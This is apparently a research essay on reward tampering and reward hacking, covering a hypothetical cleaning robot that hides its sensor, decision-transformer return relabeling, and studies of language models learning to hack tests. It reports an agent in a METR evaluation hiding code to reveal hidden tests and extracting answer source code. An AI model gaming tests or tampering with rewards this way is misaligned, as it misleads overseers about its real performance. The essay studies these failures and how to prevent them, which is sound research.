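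Bins make the request less precise. With five equal bins, asking for the top bin means asking for the top 20 percent of returns, and the cleaning robot then covers its sensor in 5 percent of episodes. With 100 bins, it does so in 90 percent.

A developer can also give the model the score itself as a number, just as a decision transformer is given a return. The forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* presents software that does this. An operator could then ask for a score of 2 even if the highest score in training was 1. The post suggests that this might improve the output, but reports no experiments. As with a target of 25 for the robot, the training data would not determine the result.

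### Asking a language model for the top score

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to make it less offensive. It generated continuations of 85,000 prompts, scored them for toxicity with Google's Perspective API, and sorted them into five bins by score. It then trained GPT-2 on all the texts, each marked with a token for its bin. Next, it generated new texts using the token for the least toxic bin, added them to the collection, sorted everything again and repeated the process. A penalty kept the model close to the original GPT-2.

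At every stage of training, the model's output was less toxic with each step to a better bin's token, so the model distinguished several levels of score, not just good from bad. Using more bins reduced toxicity further but also slightly reduced language quality.

A loop like this could undo the diluting effect of bins. Suppose the cleaning robot were trained in such a loop, with five bins and 10,000 new episodes per round, and always imitated the top bin perfectly. Its tampering rate would be 5 percent in the first round, 14 percent in the second, 32 percent in the third, 59 percent in the fourth and 100 percent in the fifth. The penalty for departing from the original model would probably slow this increase.

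Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used score tokens from the start of training instead of adding them to a finished model. They trained a 124-million-parameter network on 3.32 billion tokens of text or code. They put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score passed a threshold, and conditioned on "good" when generating text. The model produced less personal information when the tokens were present throughout training (0.0013 detected items per character) than when they were introduced halfway through (0.0018).

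The dialogue study by Sodhi and colleagues is the closest of the three to an ordinary decision transformer, because its main experiments used a fixed set of texts. A small language model wrote replies for customer-service conversations, and a program compared each reply with what the human agent had written. The return was 1 if the two were similar enough and 0 otherwise. After training on replies with both returns, the model generated replies conditioned on a return of 1.

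The table lists one result from each study, in the order above. In each study, the scorer that supplied the training scores also measured the result.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Model asked for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 | 52% | 3.5% |
| Average toxicity of generated text, from 0 to 1 | 0.0141 | 0.0011 |
| Replies similar enough to the human agent's | 27.6% | 32.1% |

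These results support the assumption that a model's choices depend on the requested return, an assumption that was often doubtful for the simulated robots. The effect also carried over to prompts for short stories, which were not part of GPT-2's training. The share of these prompts that led it to write something toxic fell from 61 percent to 1.8 percent.

However, the score token does not fully control the output. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad output. Their models were much harder to provoke than an ordinary one, but their output was still getting worse after ten rounds of searching.

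### Did the models exploit their scorers?

None of the three studies directly measured whether models exploited their scorers. The models could not have tampered with the scorers, because each one was a separate program that read the finished text. A model could only have gamed its scorer by writing text that scored higher than it deserved.

Korbak and colleagues graded their models' output with the same scorers that had labelled the training data, so a model that had learned to phrase insults in ways the toxicity classifier missed would have received a good grade. They also tested general ability, which would expose a model that avoided insults by writing nonsense, but not one that insulted people subtly. For computer code, the scorer counted violations of a style guide. The model with score tokens committed fewer violations than the ordinary model but also solved fewer programming problems.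 It is unclear whether it wrote tidy but useless code to get better scores.

Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare the texts. The raters judged Quark less toxic than GPT-2 in 21 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 percent. So people noticed the improvement too, though they saw no difference in most pairs. The raters preferred Quark and a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm equally often. By the Perspective API's scores, that model's rate of toxic prompts was 4.4 percent, slightly above Quark's 3.5 percent.

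In the same study, training only on the top bin reduced the rate of toxic prompts to 1.4 percent, but the text became less fluent and much more repetitive. This result comes closer to showing a score rise while quality fell. Lu and colleagues suspect the model had fitted too closely to a small set of texts. They also warn that their models inherit the biases and limitations of the Perspective API.

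The dialogue study has the best independent evidence. Its model also improved on several similarity measures that were not part of its reward. People who rated 100 examples on a scale of 1 to 3 gave its replies an average similarity score of 2.36, compared with 1.98 for the ordinary model's replies, which they also found less relevant. These gains would be hard to explain as exploitation of one similarity program.

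*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) measures exploitation more directly. It treats one reward as true and trains imperfect scorers to approximate it. A program then generates several answers and keeps the one that an imperfect scorer rates highest. As the number of answers grows, the true reward sometimes rises and then falls, and sometimes falls from the start. The decline is more pronounced when the scorer learned from noisy labels or few examples. This experiment selects among finished answers instead of conditioning on a score, but researchers could use the same two rewards to test score tokens by labeling the training texts with the imperfect scorer and measuring the true reward at every requested bin.

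### Training directly on hacked solutions

A language model can learn to hack from hacked training examples without any score in its input. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training Qwen-2-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, on solutions to Python problems that each came with one visible test. In their main dataset, every solution simply returned the expected answer for that test. The model learned to hack new problems, which they measured by counting solutions that passed the visible test but failed hidden ones.

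This is behaviour cloning, and the result is unsurprising because the data contained only hacks. The hacks were gaming rather than tampering, since the code never interfered with the tests. The experiment measured whether the hacking carried over to new problems of the same kind, not to different tasks.

Wichers and colleagues then used a method they call inoculation prompting to train on the same solutions without teaching the habit. They added an instruction to each training prompt that asked for code that would work only on the visible test, and left the instruction out at deployment. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training, even though every solution it trained on was a hack. When half of the solutions were correct, the model improved with all four.

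The instruction is a little like a return token because it describes the kind of solution that follows. But return tokens vary between training examples, while this instruction preceded all of them. The conditioning formula therefore predicts hacking when the instruction is present but doesn't determine what the model does without it. That depends on how the model generalises, and its earlier training on text seems to help. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the instruction's meaning mattered.

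A decision transformer trained only on a robot's log has no such knowledge, so it would have to learn the difference between tampered and honest episodes from the log itself. A developer would need to mark the tampered episodes with a label that never appears on honest ones.

Inoculation can also depend on the exact wording of the instruction. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to agree with users' solutions to maths problems. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but changing the word to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

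*Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up, suggests that the behaviour may still appear under other prompts. It examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues had reduced this by placing the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. The new study trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the same way, and the model still misbehaved on unrelated questions when given certain harmless instructions.

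In this study, the bad behaviour did spread beyond the training task. The examples were insecure code rather than reward hacks, and the input contained no return, so the study provides little evidence about tampering itself. But it resembles the cleaning robot in one important respect: a robot tested only at a target of 10 would nearly always pass, and would still cover its sensor at 20.

### Hacking after training only on honest answers

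A language model can even become more likely to hack after training on examples that contain no hacks. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each of their coding problems came with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a solution had to contain a special case for the wrong test. Azarbal and colleagues created their training data in three steps:

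1. They generated solutions with an added instruction to pass the tests, even by special-casing. With this instruction, the model hacked 28 percent of the time.
2. They generated ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. A language model judged the solutions, and the researchers checked them by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on those examples without the added instruction.

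After training, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same type. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest solutions made the model hack less.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. The filter removed the hacks but left much of the reasoning that leads to them. The model mentioned the tests in half of the training examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 percent. In some, it considered adding a special case before writing correct code.

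A model that matched its training data exactly would never hack, because none of the 146 examples contains a hack. The result therefore depends on imperfect learning. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's answers normally include reasoning about passing the tests, that the added instruction raises this to 50 percent, and that half of the answers with such reasoning end in a hack. With the instruction, 25 answers in 100 are hacks, and 25 of the 75 honest ones include the same reasoning. If the model learns from the honest answers to include it in a third of its own, and half of those still end in a hack, its hacking rate rises from 2.5 to about 17 percent.

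With the same invented numbers, hacking would fall from 40 percent to 17 percent in a model that already thought about the tests in 80 percent of its answers. Azarbal and colleagues found that training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high hacking rates. All three models still hacked more than they did after training with the instruction in place.

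Azarbal and colleagues also report that these honest examples caused nearly as much hacking as normal training on examples that were all hacks. A commenter objected that the comparison is misleading because the normal training kept the instruction to hack in its prompts, which may have taught the model to hack only on request. Other commenters suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test of their explanation.

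The input in this experiment included no return, the hacks were a form of gaming, and the researchers tested for them only on the training task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, but it could still matter for a robot's log. If a robot often picked up the cloth, put it down again and then cleaned ten tiles, its honest episodes would contain the first part of the trick. A well-trained model would put the cloth down too, but a poorly trained one might not.

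### Recontextualization and actual tampering

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that reverses the mismatch between the two prompts. It generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had permitted it. Unlike inoculation prompting, which starts with a fixed set of bad examples, this method works during reinforcement learning, when the model produces its own examples and a flawed reward may favour the bad ones.

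The method reduced misbehaviour in four settings. Three involve gaming: satisfying the evaluation criteria with poor answers, special-casing code for incorrect tests, and flattering the user. In the fourth, a model could overwrite the function that evaluated its code instead of writing correct code. Overwriting the function is reward tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it changes how the reward is computed. The result shows that training can teach a language model to tamper and that a different prompt can prevent it. But training used the reward to update the model and did not give it to the model as a target.

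A reader commenting on the forum version of the paper noted that, in one experiment, the method produced lower training reward and lower true reward than standard training. The researchers acknowledged this, but replied that the training reward still rose considerably, and by more than it did with other restrictions strong enough to prevent gaming.

Unlike the cleaning robot, language models may not need hacked examples to start cheating. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could start to game tasks after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within a conversation, without further training. A log without tampering actions therefore protects a language model less than it protects the robot, because the model has already learned many ways to cheat from its earlier training.

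### Inflated scores in the records of current agents

Logs of current AI agents can contain many inflated scores. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

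METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating runs. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
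| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

For several of the long tasks, excluding the cheating runs left no data. If someone trained a return-conditioned model on these runs with their original scores, every recorded success on those tasks would involve cheating. Asking the model for success would then mean asking it to cheat, just as setting a target of 20 means asking for the cloth. METR's report covers evaluation records, not a training log, and gives no indication that anyone has trained a model this way.

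The examples METR gives are also closer to gaming than to tampering. A model that reads a hidden answer leaves the scoring program intact, so rerunning the program would give the same passing score and wouldn't reveal the cheating. A record of how the model obtained the answer could reveal it.

METR's standard method counts a cheating run as a failure, which amounts to replacing a false return with a lower one. This only works for the cheating that METR detects, and any that it misses stays in the records as success. GPT-5.6 Sol was often fairly open about its cheating, which METR finds somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models appear to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

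## How does return relabeling stop the effect?

Return relabeling replaces the false returns in a log before training but leaves every recorded action in place, much as METR keeps a cheating run in its records but scores it as a failure. High returns are then no longer associated with tampering, so asking the model for a high return produces honest behaviour, though asking for a low one may still produce tampering.

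### The procedure

A developer who suspects tampering can relabel a log in four steps:

1. Find the suspect rewards, or recompute all of them. Footage from a ceiling camera, for example, could show which tiles the cleaning robot really cleaned. This would be a trusted reward if the robot had no way to influence the camera.
2. Rebuild the return-to-go at every step of each corrected episode.
3. Train a new model on the relabeled log.
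4. Choose a new target return from the corrected range.

One false reward distorts the return-to-go at every step up to that point in the episode. In the 90 episodes that record 20, the false rewards start at the third tile, but the return-to-go is already wrong at the dock.

| Point in the episode | Recorded return-to-go | Corrected return-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| At the dock | 20 | 2 |
| Before tile 1 | 20 | 2 |
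| Before tile 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Before tile 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Before tile 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Before tile 20 | 1 | 0 |

Correcting only the value at the dock would change the robot's decision there. But if the robot had covered its sensor after the fifth tile, the return-to-go before that action would still be false.

The developer should train the new model from scratch. No example in the relabeled log has a return of 20, so continuing to train the old network would not directly correct what it had learned about that return. The network might learn the right response to a target of 10 and still cover its sensor at a target of 20.

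Relabeling old experience is already common in preference-based learning, where a system learns a reward function from people's judgements of its behaviour. New judgements change the reward function, so the rewards stored with earlier experience become out of date. *PEBBLE* (2021) notes that the underlying learning algorithm handles a changing reward function poorly because it reuses past experience. According to the benchmark study *B-Pref* (2021), PEBBLE stabilises learning by relabeling all of the agent's past experience at every update. The same repair applies to the robot's labels, although they are false measurements rather than outdated guesses.

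### What changes in the conditioning formula

The formula for a perfectly trained model was

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Relabeling changes P(R | s, a), the probability of each return after an action, but not P(a | s), the probability of the action itself. The behaviour policy covers the sensor in 1 percent of episodes in both logs. In the original log, covering the sensor leads to a return of 20 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. In the relabeled log, which uses true returns, it always leads to a return of 2.

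The relabeled log has 990 episodes with a return of 10, all honest, and 1,000 with a return of 2, of which 100 are tampered. The probability of covering the sensor is therefore

at a target of 10: 0.01 × 0 / 0.099 = 0

at a target of 2: 0.01 × 1 / 0.1 = 0.1

If a program drew the target at random from the logged returns, the robot would still cover its sensor in 1 percent of episodes, as before. Relabeling has moved the tampering from high targets to a low one without reducing how often it happens overall.

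Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, write this kind of relabeling into the training loss:

loss = − sum over t of log p(aₜ | sₜ, ψ(g))

Here ψ is a function that replaces the original return g and leaves the states and actions unchanged. The rewards in the logs were correct, but the logs came from simulated robots with a different body mass or with noise in their joints, so the same action could yield a different reward on the robot that would use the policy. ψ adjusts the returns for this difference.

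The version that directly matches the two distributions of returns improved the decision transformer in 14 of 18 settings and raised the average score from 62.5 to 65.8. The largest gain was on a hopping robot, from 33.6 to 52.9. So relabeling returns while leaving the actions unchanged can improve a real model, although the average gain was small and the experiment did not involve tampered returns.

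### Four treatments of the tampered episodes

Suppose the developer has identified all 100 tampered episodes. The developer could replace their recorded returns with the true return of 2, give them a return below that of every honest episode, such as −100, or delete them. The developer could also mark every episode as "tampered" or "not tampered" and ask for "not tampered" at deployment. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would cover its sensor under each option.

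| Treatment | Target 10 | Target 2 | Target 20 | Model ignores the target return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| True return of 2 | 0% | 10% | Undetermined | 1% |
| Return of −100 | 0% | 0% | Undetermined | 1% |
| Deletion | 0% | 0% | Undetermined | 0% |
| Tag, with "not tampered" requested | 0% | 0% | Undetermined | 0% |

Relabeling each episode with its **true return** makes the labels accurate and keeps the whole log, including the 200 tiles the robot scrubbed in the tampered episodes. If an operator sets a target of 2, the robot cleans two tiles whether or not it covers its sensor. But a covered sensor reports about 20 clean tiles, and if the model trains on its own episodes, that false return enters the next log.

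Relabeling also depends on the model using its target. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* reports that information about the return can nearly vanish inside a decision transformer's attention layers. A model that lost this information would cover its sensor in about 1 percent of episodes at a target of 10, just as it would without relabeling.

The developer can give a tampered episode a very low return by setting every reward to 0 except the last, which becomes −100. The return-to-go is then −100 throughout the episode, a target no operator is likely to request. A value of −1 would also be below every honest return, but it is less safe. If a robot with a target of 2 cleans three tiles, its return-to-go falls to −1, the same value as in the tampered episodes. This wouldn't matter in the original log, where the robot covers its sensor only at the dock, but it could matter for a robot that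 carries the cloth around.

Relabeling also pairs the good actions in those episodes with a terrible return. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the harm from a similar problem in online preference learning. Its method gives poor-quality behaviour a reward of zero to help the reward model at the start of training. When the behaviour came from a fully trained agent, the zeros were badly wrong and the method failed. Performance also suffered when the zeros stayed fixed throughout training. The cleaning robot would lose little, because its tampered episodes contain less than 2 percent of all the tiles it scrubbed. The loss would be serious if those episodes held the only examples of a skill such as cleaning under a radiator.

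Deleting the episodes in which the robot covers the sensor makes P(a | s) zero for that action, so the formula gives it zero probability at every return left in the log. This removes 1 percent of the robot's episodes. Deletion is the only treatment whose protection doesn't depend on the model following a token.

The model also loses the contrast between good and bad behaviour. Sodhi and colleagues point out that a model learns a boundary between high and low returns when it trains on both, but not when it trains on the top returns alone. After deletion, the log has no examples of a covered sensor leading to a dirty floor.

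Nothing shows the robot what to do with a covered sensor either, and a draught could still blow the cloth over it. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) found that decision transformers get worse on long runs as their recent history drifts away from the training data. The model's error in predicting the next state rises at the same time, so a sudden rise could at least alert an operator. Keeping the tampered episodes would give the model examples of a covered sensor, but in all of them the robot scrubs two tiles and then drives over the rest. They would be more useful if some showed the robot taking the cloth off.

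Tagging the tampered examples keeps all the data and lets the operator ask for honest behaviour directly. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly adds a second number, the safety cost still to come, so the operator sets one target for reward and another for cost. Inoculation prompting also describes the bad examples to the model during training, but in words.

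If the developer adds tags but leaves the recorded returns unchanged, only the tag can stop the network from covering its sensor. A network whose actions depended on the return but not the tag would cover its sensor as often as before. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the safety costs a constrained decision transformer incurs don't necessarily match the costs requested, so the developer can't safely assume that the tag will always control the network's behavior. If the developer also replaced the recorded returns with the true ones, a network whose actions didn't depend on the tag would cover its sensor in only 10 percent of episodes at a target return of 2 and in none at a target of 10.

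For this log, deleting the tampered episodes is best because it removes very little useful behaviour and works even if the model ignores its target return. Relabeling with true returns makes more sense when the tampered episodes contain a lot of useful behaviour. It also suits a developer who has trustworthy measurements for every episode but cannot tell which ones involved tampering, because the recomputed returns will be correct for both kinds of episode.

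### Why the operator must also give up the target of 20

After any of the three treatments that change or remove the false returns, no episode has a return above 10. If the episodes are only tagged, none has both a return of 20 and the tag "not tampered". In every case the operator would be asking for something absent from the log, so the network would have to extrapolate.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) models this kind of extrapolation by assuming that the network treats an unseen return as a weighted mixture of logged ones. In its example, an agent makes two choices, each worth 0 or 1. Some logged episodes earn 1 only on the first choice, and the rest earn 1 only on the second. When the requested total is 2, the model acts as if it were 1 and picks each first action equally often, so the request doesn't steer it toward earning 1 both times.

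A model trained on the true returns could extrapolate to a target of 20 in several ways. If it treated 20 as 10, it would never cover its sensor. If it imitated the whole log, it would cover it in 1 percent of episodes, and if it treated 20 as 2, in 10 percent. All three rates are far below the original 100 percent, so relabeling probably helps at a target of 20 too. But a real network may not behave like any mixture of logged episodes.

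The quality of the log may matter too. Nguyen and colleagues conditioned a model without a transformer on returns above those in its data. It stayed reliable when trained on logs with many good episodes, but its performance fell quickly when trained on a log of mostly poor ones. The robot's log is closer to the poor one, since about nine tenths of its honest episodes have recorded returns below 10. The decision transformer was more reliable in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it could ignore the return token. Its performance also fell quickly at unseen returns when they merged the return and the state into a single token.

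Developers usually set the target to the highest return in the data, according to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A program that looks this up in the relabeled log will find 10. The danger is that a program will still use a target of 20 saved in a settings file before the relabeling. The percentile rule adjusts automatically. With true returns, every episode in the top 5 percent has ten clean tiles, and the tampering rate falls from 18.8 percent to zero.

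A developer can also teach the model a safe response to requests that are too high. When an operator asks a constrained decision transformer for more reward than the cost limit allows, the request matches no logged episode, so training pairs such requests with the safe episode that has the highest reward. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same technique and adds learned estimates of reward and cost, because choosing the two targets by hand takes a lot of trial and error. For the cleaning robot, the developer could copy the 990 honest episodes with ten clean tiles and add 10 to every return-to-go in the copies. A target of 20 would then produce ten clean tiles. The developer would need to make separate copies for targets of 12 or 15.

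The rewards that the program subtracts during deployment should also come from a trustworthy source. Suppose a robot with a target of 2 covers its sensor and scrubs two tiles, which brings the return-to-go to 0. At the third tile, the covered sensor reports another reward, and the return-to-go becomes −1. No episode in a log with true returns contains that value. If the rewards came from the ceiling camera instead, the return-to-go would stay at 0, as it does in the relabeled episodes.

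### Scoring with a reward function that the robot cannot change

Everitt and colleagues propose a related safeguard for agents that plan ahead, which they call current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). An ordinary agent scores each predicted future state with the reward function that will be in force by then. An agent of the proposed kind, choosing an action at step k, scores all of them with the function in force now:

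sum over later steps t of R(sₜ; Θₖ)

where Θₖ stands for the settings of the reward function at step k. An action that changes the settings later adds nothing to this sum, so the agent has no reason to take it for the sake of the score. The argument assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the reward function doesn't itself affect the world. It also matters how the agent plans. If it expects its later actions to follow a changed reward function, it may try to prevent the change, including a correction by its designers. If it plans as though it would keep the present function, it has no reason to interfere either way.

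A developer can apply the same idea to a log by scoring every episode with one fixed function. In the grid world with diamonds and rocks, this would replace the recorded total of 30 with the intended −10, whatever the agent had done to the floor tiles. The agent's actions cannot alter this function because the developer applies it after the episode ends.

Relabeling also helps when the reward function starts out wrong. In one version of the grid world, the function initially favours rocks, and the agent has to visit a user to get it corrected. An agent that used its current function would collect rocks until then, but a developer who relabels the episodes afterwards can apply the corrected function to all of them.

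A fixed function alone would not correct the cleaning robot's log, however. The robot never changed its reward function, so running it again on the recorded sensor readings would return 20 again. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the inputs as a separate problem and suggest two ways to address it:

- The reward function can use the whole history of actions and observations. For the robot, it could then take account of the pull on the cloth and count only the tiles where the brush was running.
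- The reward function can use the agent's beliefs about the world, taken from its own predictive model. A robot that had driven over a dirty tile with its brush off might still represent the tile as dirty, whatever the sensor reported. The reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly.

A suitable history-based function provably exists whenever some fixed policy can reliably do the task. But the proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, and anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly. A useful function has to recognise a clean floor however the robot cleaned it. The ceiling camera is a simpler solution, as long as the robot cannot interfere with it.

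These proposals remove an agent's reason to tamper. A decision transformer has no such reason, so their proofs don't apply to it directly. Relabeling does use their method of breaking the causal link between interference and reward. Covering the sensor can still affect the corrected return by leaving the floor dirty, but no longer by hiding the dirt.

### Experiments that corrected wrong rewards

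The Robust Decision Transformer, which Xu and colleagues tested on logs with altered rewards, comes closest to the full procedure. During training, it predicts each reward as well as each action and tracks the usual size of its errors. If a logged reward is unusually far from the prediction, it permanently replaces that reward with the prediction and recalculates the returns-to-go.

Two techniques besides the correction also helped this model outscore an ordinary decision transformer. The model randomly drops parts of its internal representation during training, and it gives less weight to examples it predicts badly. Each technique helped when Xu and colleagues tested it separately, but the weighting seemed to contribute most, particularly when the rewards were wrong. Random errors are easier to find than tampering because they don't fit the rest of the data. A reward of 1 after the robot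 covers its sensor fits the log very well, so the correction would probably leave it in place.

Evidence from outside the log can correct errors that look normal within it. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a single recording of an expert. Their method, Reward Gap Minimization, adds a learned correction to each logged reward. It adjusts the corrections until the best policy under the new rewards visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert. They tested it on 12 logs of simulated robots after flipping the signs of half or all of the rewards. Flipping half the signs at random cancels out the true return on average, so it is a harder test than flipping 30 percent.

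| Method | True rewards | Half the signs flipped | All signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| Reward Gap Minimization | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

The first three are ordinary value-based methods. Behaviour cloning scored 39.5. The correction recovered most of what the other methods lost when half the signs were flipped, but it was only slightly better than cloning when all of them were flipped.

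Li, Hu and colleagues also gave the corrected rewards to other offline methods, which then recovered most of their lost performance. This is good evidence that one program can repair a log for another to learn from. However, none of those methods was return-conditioned, and a decision transformer would be harder to use with the corrected rewards. These rewards are higher for behaviour that resembles the expert's, and they are no longer a count of anything in particular. An operator who wanted ten clean tiles could not simply enter 10, and would have to look up what return the good episodes now have.

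People can also supply the outside evidence by comparing episodes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a flawed reward function and a policy trained on it. The method learns a correction from preferences between that policy's episodes and those of a reference policy. Training keeps the correction small for pairs the flawed function already ranks correctly. When the function ranks a pair wrongly, training mainly lowers the worse episode's reward and leaves the better one's unchanged. For the robot, this would lower the reward for driving over dirt with a covered sensor.

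On several tasks known to produce reward hacking, the method did at least as well as the alternatives, including learning a whole reward function from preferences. It also needed far fewer comparisons. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so they were probably more consistent than real people's would be. The repaired reward function was used to train new policies online, but a developer could also apply it to the steps of an old log.

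None of these experiments relabeled returns that the behaviour policy itself had falsified. Researchers could fill this gap by training a decision transformer on each treated version of the cleaning-robot gridworld log with 1 percent tampering. A target of 2 would be the most informative. With true returns, the covering rate at that target should rise from zero to about 10 percent, and a target of 10 should produce no covering.

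## When does relabeling leave the tampering in place?

Relabeling works only if the new returns are free of the error in the old ones. Returns from a secure ceiling camera meet this condition. But many relabeling methods calculate the new returns from the recorded rewards, and a developer with better evidence may still miss some tampered episodes. In both cases, the highest returns in the log can still come from tampering.

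### New labels from old rewards

A decision transformer has trouble combining the good parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. If an episode starts well and ends badly, its low return counts against its good start. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-Learning Decision Transformer*, address this by relabeling the log. They first run conservative Q-learning, which gives a deliberately low estimate V(s) of the return still obtainable from each state. A program then works through each episode from the last step to the first and computes

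new Rₜ = rₜ + max(new Rₜ₊₁, V(sₜ₊₁))

If the estimate is higher than the actual return from the rest of the episode, relabeling raises the label, because the agent could probably have done better from that point. An ordinary decision transformer then trains on the new labels.

In a small grid world where the best possible return was 50, Yamagata and colleagues used 100 random episodes, none with a return above −10. A decision transformer trained on the original returns averaged a return of 15.9, and one trained on the relabeled returns averaged 42.2.

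The formula can raise a label above the recorded return-to-go but cannot lower it. In the cleaning robot's log, the 90 tampered episodes that record a return of 20 therefore keep that label at the dock, whatever the value estimates are. A perfectly trained model given a target of 20 still covers its sensor every time.

Relabeling does change the other labels. If the value estimates match the recorded rewards, a robot with a covered sensor has an expected return of about 19 from the first tile onward, so the labels in the ten episodes where the cloth fell off rise from 10 to 19. A robot that leaves the dock with a clear sensor has an expected return of at most 10, and the program gives the label 10 to leaving the dock in all 9,900 honest episodes, even those with only two clean tiles. This raises the label of the honest action, but covering the sensor still has the highest label.

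At a target of 10, the model trained on the new labels never covers its sensor and cleans ten tiles every time, up from an average of 9.92 with the recorded returns. An operator who tested only this target could reasonably conclude that relabeling had solved the problem.

Stitching can also spread tampering to situations where it never occurred. Suppose the log also has honest episodes that start in a corridor, where the robot can drive either to the dock or straight to the dirty floor. None has a recorded return above 10. The dock has an estimated value of 19 because the robot could cover its sensor there, so the program labels driving from the corridor to the dock with 19 and driving straight to the floor with 10. At a target of 19, the model would drive to the dock, a route it learned from honest episodes, and then cover its sensor, although no logged episode contains that whole sequence.

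The honest action can get the same label as covering the sensor if the robot can still tamper later. Suppose the robot carries the cloth, the cloth always stays on once placed, and the log includes examples of covering at every point along the floor. Scrubbing the first tile then has a label of 1 + 19 = 20, the same as covering the sensor immediately. A robot whose model is given a target of 20 could scrub until its battery was empty and cover its sensor only for the last ten tiles. The floor would be as clean as after an honest run, but the measured return would still be 20.

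Yamagata and colleagues used correct rewards, but one of their results shows how inflated value estimates can cause harm. On a log from a two-legged walker that received its whole reward at the end of each episode, conservative Q-learning overestimated the value of most states. The relabeled model scored 30.3, while an ordinary decision transformer scored 64.6. Making the estimates more conservative raised the relabeled model's score to 46.9. More conservative estimates would not remove the false 20 from the robot's log, because that number comes from the recorded rewards.

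### Hindsight and worst-case labels

Hindsight relabeling replaces the requested return with the return the episode recorded. If an operator asks for 10 and the robot records 7, the episode becomes an example of 7. This corrects for a missed request but not for a false measurement, so an episode in which the robot covers its sensor and records 20 becomes an example of 20. The recorded returns in a fixed log are already hindsight labels, so relabeling the cleaning robot's log changes nothing.

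Worst-case labels are more promising when tampering sometimes fails. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, by Tang, Marques and colleagues, studies games in which a high logged return may only mean that the opponent played badly. Their method labels each action with the return it would bring if the opponent chose the most damaging reply found in the log and the player then responded as well as possible. In one of their games, one action guarantees a return of 1 and the other only 0. With a target of 6, the highest possible return, an ordinary decision transformer chose the safer action 46 percent of the time. A model trained on worst-case labels chose it 99.9 percent of the time.

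To use this method on the robot's log, a developer would have to treat whatever makes the cloth fall off as an opponent. The worst recorded return after covering is 10, the same as the best return from honest cleaning. The table shows the labels at the dock under each method.

| Source of the label | Covers sensor, cloth stays on | Covers sensor, cloth falls off | Leaves dock, cleans ten tiles | Leaves dock, cleans two tiles |
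|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded return | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Hindsight | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Q-Learning Decision Transformer | 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Exact worst case | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| True return | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

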